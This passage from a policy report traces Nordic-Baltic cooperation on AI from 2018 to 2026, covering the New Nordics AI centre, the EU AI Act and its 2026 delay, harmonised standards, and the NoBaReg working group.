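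Nordic Innovation connected the call to a decision from autumn 2023, when the Nordic prime ministers asked their ministers for Nordic cooperation to track how people and states used AI to spread disinformation, and to consider a joint task force. *Nordic digital resilience* (2023), from the Prime Minister's Office in Iceland, describes the aim as countering challenges to democracy. Heads of government were now backing work on AI, as they had not in 2018, but to address a problem that the declaration does not mention.

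The experts' ideas reached a wider audience on 30 August 2024, when more than 100 people from governments, companies, universities and foundations met in Copenhagen for the Nordic-Baltic High-Level Forum on AI Readiness. The organisers were DI Digital, which represents Danish digital companies, Digital Dogme, a Danish business alliance for digital skills, and the ADD Project, a research project on algorithms and democracy. Their report, *AI Vision for the Nordic region* (2024), called for the region to lead the world in adopting AI at scale by 2030. Its three main proposals were a Nordic centre for applied AI, a hub that would publish evidence on AI skills every year, and a repeat of the forum.

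The recommendations overlap heavily with the 2018 declaration. The organisers also wanted codes of conduct on trustworthy AI, a data hub, and a network of executives to share data across borders. They were more specific than the ministers had been, proposing for instance to put the skills hub in an existing organisation to keep costs down. But the organisers alone were responsible for the recommendations, and no government had agreed to pay for them. The Secretary General of the Council of Ministers promised to bring the recommendations before the relevant councils.

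The digital ministers met in Stockholm on 8 November and continued discussing the centre. Latvia's Ministry of Smart Administration and Regional Development expected it to help companies and authorities share knowledge and to bring the countries' rules closer together. The ministry also thought Latvia's own planned AI centre could be part of the arrangement. The ministers' joint statement that month, however, was about seabed communication cables and the ability to repair them after accidents or sabotage, according to the Government of Sweden's *Enhanced Nordic-Baltic cooperation on security for critical subsea infrastructure* (2024). Security had become a main concern of the digital cooperation, and other subjects drew ministers' attention away from it less than from AI.

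The next programme, the Nordic Council of Ministers' *Nordic-Baltic Co-operation Programme for Digitalisation 2025–2030* (2024), has three goals: the digital and green transition, a secure and connected region, and a "human-centric digital transformation". The last is close to the 2018 aim that AI should serve humans better, but it applies to digitalisation as a whole.

### New Nordics AI

New Nordics AI, the centre that the experts had proposed, opened in Helsinki on 22 October 2025. It is the governments' largest joint result in AI so far. Nordic Innovation's experts recommended a centre in 2024, Nordic Innovation paid for a pilot project, and the Council of Ministers then granted DKK 30 million over three years, as Nordic Innovation described in *Nordic-Baltic AI Center becomes a reality*. The 2018 declaration is connected to the centre only indirectly, through the programme that cited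 it.

The grant equals about €4 million, or less than one Danish krone for each of the region's roughly 33 million people over the whole period. That is enough for a secretariat and some projects, but far too little to buy the computing power needed to train large models. The grant covers only the start-up phase, so the centre will need a new grant or other income afterwards.

Five national organisations formed the centre: AI Sweden, AI Finland, Digital Dogme, TEK Norge and Iceland's Almannarómur, which works on language technology. Its main secretariat is in Stockholm, according to New Nordics AI's *Nordic-Baltic AI Center to catalyze rapid uptake of AI across the region*. The governments pay for the work but leave it mainly to organisations close to business and research. Such organisations know what companies need and can act without waiting for a ministerial meeting, but they are also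 likely to focus more on faster adoption, the centre's stated purpose, than on questions such as when an authority should not use AI at all.

The Baltic states had signed the 2018 declaration as equals but were not among the founders of New Nordics AI. At the launch, the Nordic Council of Ministers expected them to join soon (*New centre for artificial intelligence launched to promote use of AI*, 2025). They became partners more than a year later, on 6 November 2026. Latvia's national AI centre had already signed a three-year agreement with New Nordics AI in Riga on 21 October. The agreement covers the EU AI Act, technology for the region's languages, use of AI in business, and digital skills (Šimonytė, *Latvia joins Nordic-Baltic AI cooperation network*, 2026). A Latvian company would gain a contact point that could, for instance, find it a Danish hospital willing to test its software.

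The centre has so far delivered mostly groundwork. In April 2026 Cecilia Leveaux, an adviser at the Council of Ministers, told the compliance news service GRIP that the centre had begun to map where the countries could work together, starting with data centres, energy and the data economy (*New Nordics AI brings innovation to the Nordic-Baltic AI cooperation*). It was also running a network on the EU AI Act. This was a reasonable start for a centre six months old, but it is too early to say whether any company or authority uses AI better because of it.

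Language is the clearest case for working together. A company that sells worldwide gains little from making its model good at Icelandic, which has a few hundred thousand speakers, so small languages may get worse tools. A week after the launch, the Nordic culture ministers agreed to fund a network on language models. New Nordics AI leads the network, which Digital Watch's *Nordic ministers fund AI language model network* describes as one of the centre's first projects.

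In September 2026, Nina Teigland of Norway's Language Council went further, arguing in *Norden sammen for bedre språkmodeller* (Teigland, 2026) that the Nordic countries should develop their own models, because they are a small market for the technology giants and their interests sometimes differ from those of the companies. A network can share texts, tests and expertise at low cost. Building competitive models would cost far more than the centre's whole budget, and the countries would have to weigh that against adapting existing models.

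The ministers continued to be more precise about electronic identification than about AI. In November 2025 they adopted a declaration on digital identity wallets, the apps in which people will store official proof of who they are. They called for harmonised requirements for wallet providers and for coordination to avoid duplicate work on certification, goals concrete enough that a company could tell from its next application whether they had been met.

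### The Copenhagen meeting of November 2026

The Baltic partners joined at a second high-level forum in Copenhagen. The forum's 14 recommendations included making it easier for AI companies to operate across borders, using tested AI more widely in health care, and covering AI in teacher training. Training teachers would be one of the more effective ways to act on the 2018 declaration's point about skills, since each teacher reaches many pupils, but the results would take years to appear.

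The digital ministers met in the city on the same day, 6 November, and adopted a joint statement on digital sovereignty, meaning the region's ability to develop and control the technology it depends on. They said the region had come to rely too much on a few providers of critical digital services, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026). They pointed to cooperation on buying cloud connectivity and protecting subsea cables. Šimonytė adds that they wanted to remain open to international partners and fair competition.

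In 2018 the ministers addressed dependence on suppliers only through technical standards. Joint purchasing is a stronger tool, because a supplier can ignore one small country's request for an easy way out of a contract but has more to lose by refusing the same request from eight governments.

At the meeting Norway's digitalisation minister, Torgeir Micaelsen, announced that the safety of the most advanced AI models would be his country's main priority when it chairs the cooperation in 2027. Norway will follow up on the September 2026 call by its prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, for AI to remain under human direction, oversight and control. Neither the 2018 declaration nor most of the later joint projects deal with this subject.

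Almost all the companies that build such models are outside the region, so the governments alone cannot make the models safe. They could, for example, pool their experts to test models before public authorities use them, or agree on what to ask for in Brussels. Micaelsen has so far announced a priority, much as Eriksson did in 2018. A budget, a work plan or a named group of officials early in 2027 would be the first sign that Norway intends to go further than Sweden did.

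## Regulation and the region's voice in the EU, 2018 to 2026

Three of the declaration's seven points depend mainly on the EU: avoiding unnecessary regulation, basing AI on common standards and giving AI a prominent place in the Digital Single Market. Each government could choose not to pass its own AI law, but an EU law would still apply in most of the region. The region's influence in the EU, which the ministers had wanted to strengthen since 2017, therefore mattered more for these points than most of what they did at home.

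### Who has a say

Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Sweden vote in the Council of the EU, where the member states' ministers amend and adopt laws together with the European Parliament. The six have about 6 per cent of the EU's population. Most market laws need the support of 55 per cent of the member states, representing 65 per cent of the population, so the six cannot pass or block one without larger allies.

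Norway and Iceland must adopt every EU law relevant to the European Economic Area. In June 2024 an adviser from the secretariat of the European Free Trade Association, which assists both countries, explained the process to NoBaReg, a working group of Nordic and Baltic officials. According to NoBaReg's *Agenda* (2024), he stressed that the two countries adopt the EU's digital laws through a formal procedure and do not transfer legislative power to the EU. They can send experts and papers to Brussels while the Commission is drafting a law, but they have no seat in the Council when it decides.

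Åland is in the EU as part of Finland, which votes on its behalf. EU law on AI does not apply in the Faroe Islands, although a Faroese company that sells an AI system in the EU has to comply with it.

The region can therefore have a common voice only if the six EU member states argue in the Council for positions they have already agreed with the other four governments. The ten could agree such positions in MR-DIGITAL, but they have no known joint position on the EU AI Act.

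### The two papers of 2020

Most of the six looked for allies elsewhere. Four of them belonged to D9+, an informal group of digitally advanced EU states. On 22 June the group issued a declaration on responsible AI (D9+, 2020). Its ten signatories wanted a single market for AI and a "risk-based approach", meaning stricter rules for uses that can do more harm. They did not say what the rules should contain, but promised to work out a joint position with other member states.

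They did so in October, in Denmark and 13 other EU member states' *Innovative and Trustworthy AI*. The position paper asked for several things:

- The EU should look for risks that existing law does not cover, and legislate for those.
- High-risk AI should be "the exception rather than the rule".
- The assessment of a risk should take in both the likelihood and the size of the harm, as well as the sector and the use.
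- New requirements should not overlap with existing ones.
- A voluntary European label should show buyers which applications are secure, responsible and ethical.

The third request would keep the high-risk category narrow. For example, an employer might use one program to translate job applications and another to reject applicants, but an error in the second would do much more harm.

| Government | Position in EU lawmaking | D9+ declaration, June 2020 | Position paper, October 2020 |
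|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | Votes | Signed | Signed |
| Estonia | Votes | Signed | Signed |
| Finland | Votes | Signed | Signed |
| Sweden | Votes | Signed | Signed |
| Latvia | Votes | Did not sign | Signed |
| Lithuania | Votes | Did not sign | Did not sign |
| Norway, Iceland | Apply EEA-relevant law without a vote | Not EU members | Not EU members |
| Åland | Finland votes for it | No separate signature | No separate signature |
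| Faroe Islands | Outside the EU and EEA | Not an EU member | Not an EU member |

Lithuania's reasons for staying out are unknown, and its absence does not show that it disagreed. Denmark probably led the work, since both texts list it first among the signatories, out of alphabetical order.

The October 2020 paper resembles the 2018 declaration. The 2018 ministers wanted to avoid unnecessary regulation because AI was developing rapidly, and the 2020 ministers preferred "soft law", such as labels and self-regulation, partly because the technology was "fast-evolving". Both groups saw responsible AI as a competitive advantage and wanted standards. Unlike the declaration, the 2020 paper includes a test for when regulation is necessary. There must be a serious risk that existing law does not deal with, which in effect puts the burden of proof on those who want a new rule.

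This is only weak evidence that the declaration influenced the paper. Neither of the 2020 texts mentions the declaration, and nine of the paper's 14 signatories had nothing to do with it. A state secretary for foreign trade, not the digital minister, signed the paper for Sweden. The Commission had also suggested a voluntary label in a white paper that February, and the October paper reads in part as a reply to that white paper.

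### What the AI Act regulates

The Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, and the EU published the final law in July 2024. The European Commission's *AI Act* describes four levels of risk:

- The Act bans practices such as social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces.
- It sets strict duties for high-risk systems, which include programs that sort CVs, score exams or assess people for loans, and AI safety components in products such as surgical robots.
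- It requires openness about some uses, for instance telling people that they are talking to a chatbot.
- It adds no duties for the rest.

A program that predicts how much milk a shop should order is in the last group, while one that a welfare office uses to judge benefit claims is high-risk. During the negotiations over the Act, the Council and the Parliament added a chapter on general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT.

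The Act relies heavily on common standards, another of the points from 2018. The law states in general terms what a high-risk system must achieve, such as being accurate enough for its purpose. The Commission then asks the European standards bodies to write the technical details. If it accepts the result and publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, the document becomes a harmonised standard. Companies do not have to follow the standard, but authorities presume that those that do are complying with the law. A small firm without lawyers can follow a standard much more easily than it can interpret the Act.

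The weakness of this design is that the law depends on standards that outside bodies have to write. According to the October 2026 update of the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), the Commission requested the standards for high-risk systems in May 2023. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first harmonised standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, and the rest are still in development.

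NoBaReg's members worried about who writes such standards. NoBaReg's *Annotated agenda* (2025) for June includes the question of whether the process is democratic enough for a legal system like the EU's. Two months earlier, a Danish official had reported from a committee writing standards for the Data Act, an EU law on access to data. The concerns listed in NoBaReg's *Annotated agenda* (2025) for that meeting include extensive change requests from Microsoft, a participation cost of about DKK 25,000 and limited coordination between the Nordic and Baltic countries, whose ministers had agreed in 2018 to promote standards together.

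### Whether the Act contradicts the declaration

Arguably, the governments got what they had promised to avoid. The five that signed the October paper wanted to use existing law and soft law as far as possible. The Act puts binding duties on companies and authorities, with fines for breaking them. It identifies many high-risk systems by a list of uses, which is fairly close to the method the five had criticised, although the final text exempts some listed systems that pose no significant risk. The Act also regulates general-purpose models, which the paper did not ask for.

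But the same five governments had accepted that the EU needed a "risk-based legislative framework" for risks that existing law did not cover, and they wanted to prevent a patchwork of national laws. Although an EU law adds rules, it can lower costs for an Estonian company that sells recruitment software in ten countries, because complying with one AI law takes less work than complying with ten. The Act puts no new requirements on most AI systems, as the five had wanted. All 27 member states, including Lithuania, backed the final compromise in February 2024.

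The six seem to have come to see some AI law as necessary. This is not certain, because a government may vote for a compromise only because it prefers it to no agreement, and little is public about what each of them argued for between 2021 and 2023. Sweden chaired the Council in the first half of 2023, but a chair has to speak for all the member states. The clearest evidence since then comes from 2025, when Swedish and Danish leaders criticised the Act mostly for its timing and the missing standards.

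### The delay of 2025 and 2026

IAPP's *Support for AI Act pause grows but parameters still unclear* reported that Henna Virkkunen, the Finnish commissioner for digital policy, told EU ministers on 5 June 2025 that they "should not rule out postponing some parts" of the AI Act if standards were late. Later that month, Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, told his parliament that the Act was an example of confusing EU regulation because it would take effect without common standards, according to Biometric Update's *Should the EU put a pause on rolling out the AI Act?*. His office confirmed that he would raise the idea of a pause with other EU leaders. He was the first head of government to call for a pause, according to Privacy Daily's *Sweden Confirms Push for AI Act Pause; EC Hints at Simplifying Measure* (2025), but the Commission had already been considering one.

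Denmark took the same side in October, while chairing the Council. Its digital minister, Caroline Stage Olsen, said of the companies waiting for standards: "if they can't comply, what's the point?" Agence Europe's *Danish Presidency of Council of EU still pushing for regulatory pause* reports that she also connected the pause with reducing burdens on industry, which goes further than waiting for standards. Denmark itself had made some preparations for the AI Act. The law firm Bird & Bird describes a Danish act on supervision and penalties under the AI Act that was to apply from 2 August 2025.

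On 19 November 2025, the Commission proposed amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The Council gave final approval on 29 June 2026, and the amendments entered into force on 27 July, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

| Rule | Original date | Date after the amendments |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
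| Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| At least one regulatory sandbox per country | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
| Marking of AI-generated content, for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent, or child abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |

The amendments also limit duplication. According to *Artificial Intelligence*, the Council of the EU's press release on the final approval, the changes include removing machinery from the Act's direct scope and letting the Commission stop parts of the Act from applying where rules for medical devices, toys or lifts already contain similar requirements. The October 2020 paper had called for this kind of relief.

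The legal scholar Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, called the changes more cosmetic than real. She thinks the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too strict and that the EU has only gained time. She is right that most of the duties remain. This suits a government that mainly wanted the standards to be ready first, but is disappointing for one that considers the duties unnecessary. The new ban shows that the governments could still agree on more regulation when the harm was clear enough.

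People from the region held several key posts in this process. Besides Virkkunen and the Danish chair, the Swedish politician Arba Kokalari was one of the Parliament's two lead negotiators, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*. None of them spoke for the region, because commissioners and Council chairs have to act for the whole EU and Kokalari represented the Parliament.

No open dispute among the eight states over the delay is on record, but the positions of Finland and the Baltic states are less well documented than those of Sweden and Denmark. Differences in how the countries apply rules they already share are better documented. Hanne Marie Motzfeldt, a law professor at the University of Copenhagen, told NoBaReg in June 2024 that the region's countries interpreted the EU's data protection law in widely different ways, and that their interpretations might take another five to ten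 years to align. If they also interpret the AI Act differently, a hiring program acceptable in Tallinn could need changes in Copenhagen.

### Norway, Iceland and the AI Act

The Act becomes binding in Norway and Iceland only after a joint committee of the EU and the EEA countries has added it to the EEA Agreement. It is unclear whether the committee had done this by early December 2026. The process can be slow. The Data Act was still not part of the agreement in April 2025, more than a year after the EU had adopted it.

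Norway has prepared for the Act anyway. The Norwegian Government's *Paving the way for safe and innovative use of AI in Norway* announces that the country's communications authority, Nkom, will coordinate supervision and be the contact point for the EU. A late start for the Act in Norway would mainly affect systems that companies and authorities use within the country, because Norwegian exporters have to follow the Act for anything they sell in Sweden or Denmark.

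### NoBaReg

NoBaReg's ten members are the same ten that signed the 2018 declaration, judging by the contact list in the Danish Agency for Digital Government's *Nordic-Baltic Working Group on EU Regulation*. The Nordic Council of Ministers has funded the group since 2022. Norway's digitalisation agency ran it first, Denmark's took over for 2025 and 2026, and Latvia is due to follow on 1 November 2026. Its officials compare how their countries apply EU digital laws, including which authority should supervise a law and what fines that authority should impose. NordForsk lists both the group and the declaration in its overview of Nordic work on AI, but does not connect them.

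NoBaReg's *Agenda* (2022) records that at their first meeting, in November 2022, the members agreed that they were "not a political network" and that nothing would leave the group without everyone's consent. *Nordic-Baltic working group on regulatory issues*, from Norway's agency Digdir, adds that the group does not deal with laws still under negotiation in the EU. These limits make it easier for officials to speak freely, but they also keep them out of the early legislative phase, where the ministers had wanted more influence in 2017.

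The AI Act was part of the group's original mandate, but the members set it aside in 2022 because the EU had not adopted it yet. By April 2025 the Act was in force, but the mandate no longer included AI. The Nordic Council of Ministers had not settled where to handle AI either, as one of its advisers told the group in June 2024. So when Estonia asked NoBaReg about working together on regulatory sandboxes, the coordinators could offer only to meet and to look for support elsewhere.

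The group has had about DKK 1 million for activities until October 2026. It chose to develop two online tools: a map of the boards that oversee EU digital laws, and a guide to how those laws, including the AI Act, overlap. A hospital that wants to train a program on patient data could use such a guide to see which laws apply. In February 2026 the coordinators presented interim results from an "EU Law Explorer", according to NoBaReg's *Agenda* (2026).

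NoBaReg has at times come close to politics. In June 2025 its members saw value in giving the Commission consistent messages about the EU's data laws. In November they heard a presentation on the Digital Omnibus five days after the Commission proposed it, but NoBaReg's *Annotated agenda* (2025) for that meeting records no joint position. The members deliberately keep their minutes less detailed than their discussions, so they may still have influenced one another in ways that were not recorded.

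### The AI Act Implementation Network

A separate project for companies, the AI Act Implementation Network, runs from 2025 to 2026. New Nordics AI leads it and Nordic Innovation funds it. Nordic Innovation's *Establishing a Nordic AI Act Implementation Network* describes the aim as collecting each country's existing tools and advice and making them available across the region, above all to small firms without lawyers. The core members are the national AI associations behind New Nordics AI, which want to admit other members.

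Nordic Innovation lists no results so far. The network has moved into its next phase, according to GRIP's *Turning Nordic-Baltic AI collaboration into action*, a 2026 interview with the interim leaders of New Nordics AI. One of them, Iida Lähdemäki, said they aimed to build an "AI Support Hub" for companies and authorities that year. She said most companies wanted to know what the Act meant in real situations. She also wanted the centre to bring regulators together so that regulation would not hinder innovation, an aim similar to the 2018 declaration's point on unnecessary regulation.

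New Nordics AI also intends to develop policy proposals and support a stronger Nordic-Baltic voice in the EU. At its launch, it disclosed that its funders include Google and Microsoft, which both have a large interest in how the EU regulates AI. The funding does not prove that the companies influence the centre's positions, but the governments should be careful about letting the centre speak for the region on the AI Act.

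The Nordic Council of Ministers has since commissioned a preliminary study, the Nordic AI Union, that covers Estonia's question about sandboxes. According to NeIC's *Joining forces in developing AI ecosystem* (2026), the study maps the support and rules that companies meet in the Nordic and Baltic countries. It also looks at what a joint sandbox would need, and New Nordics AI plans to build on it. The Act allows member states to set up a sandbox together, which could save small countries money and give a company one place to test a product for several markets. The governments have until the new deadline of August 2027 to decide.
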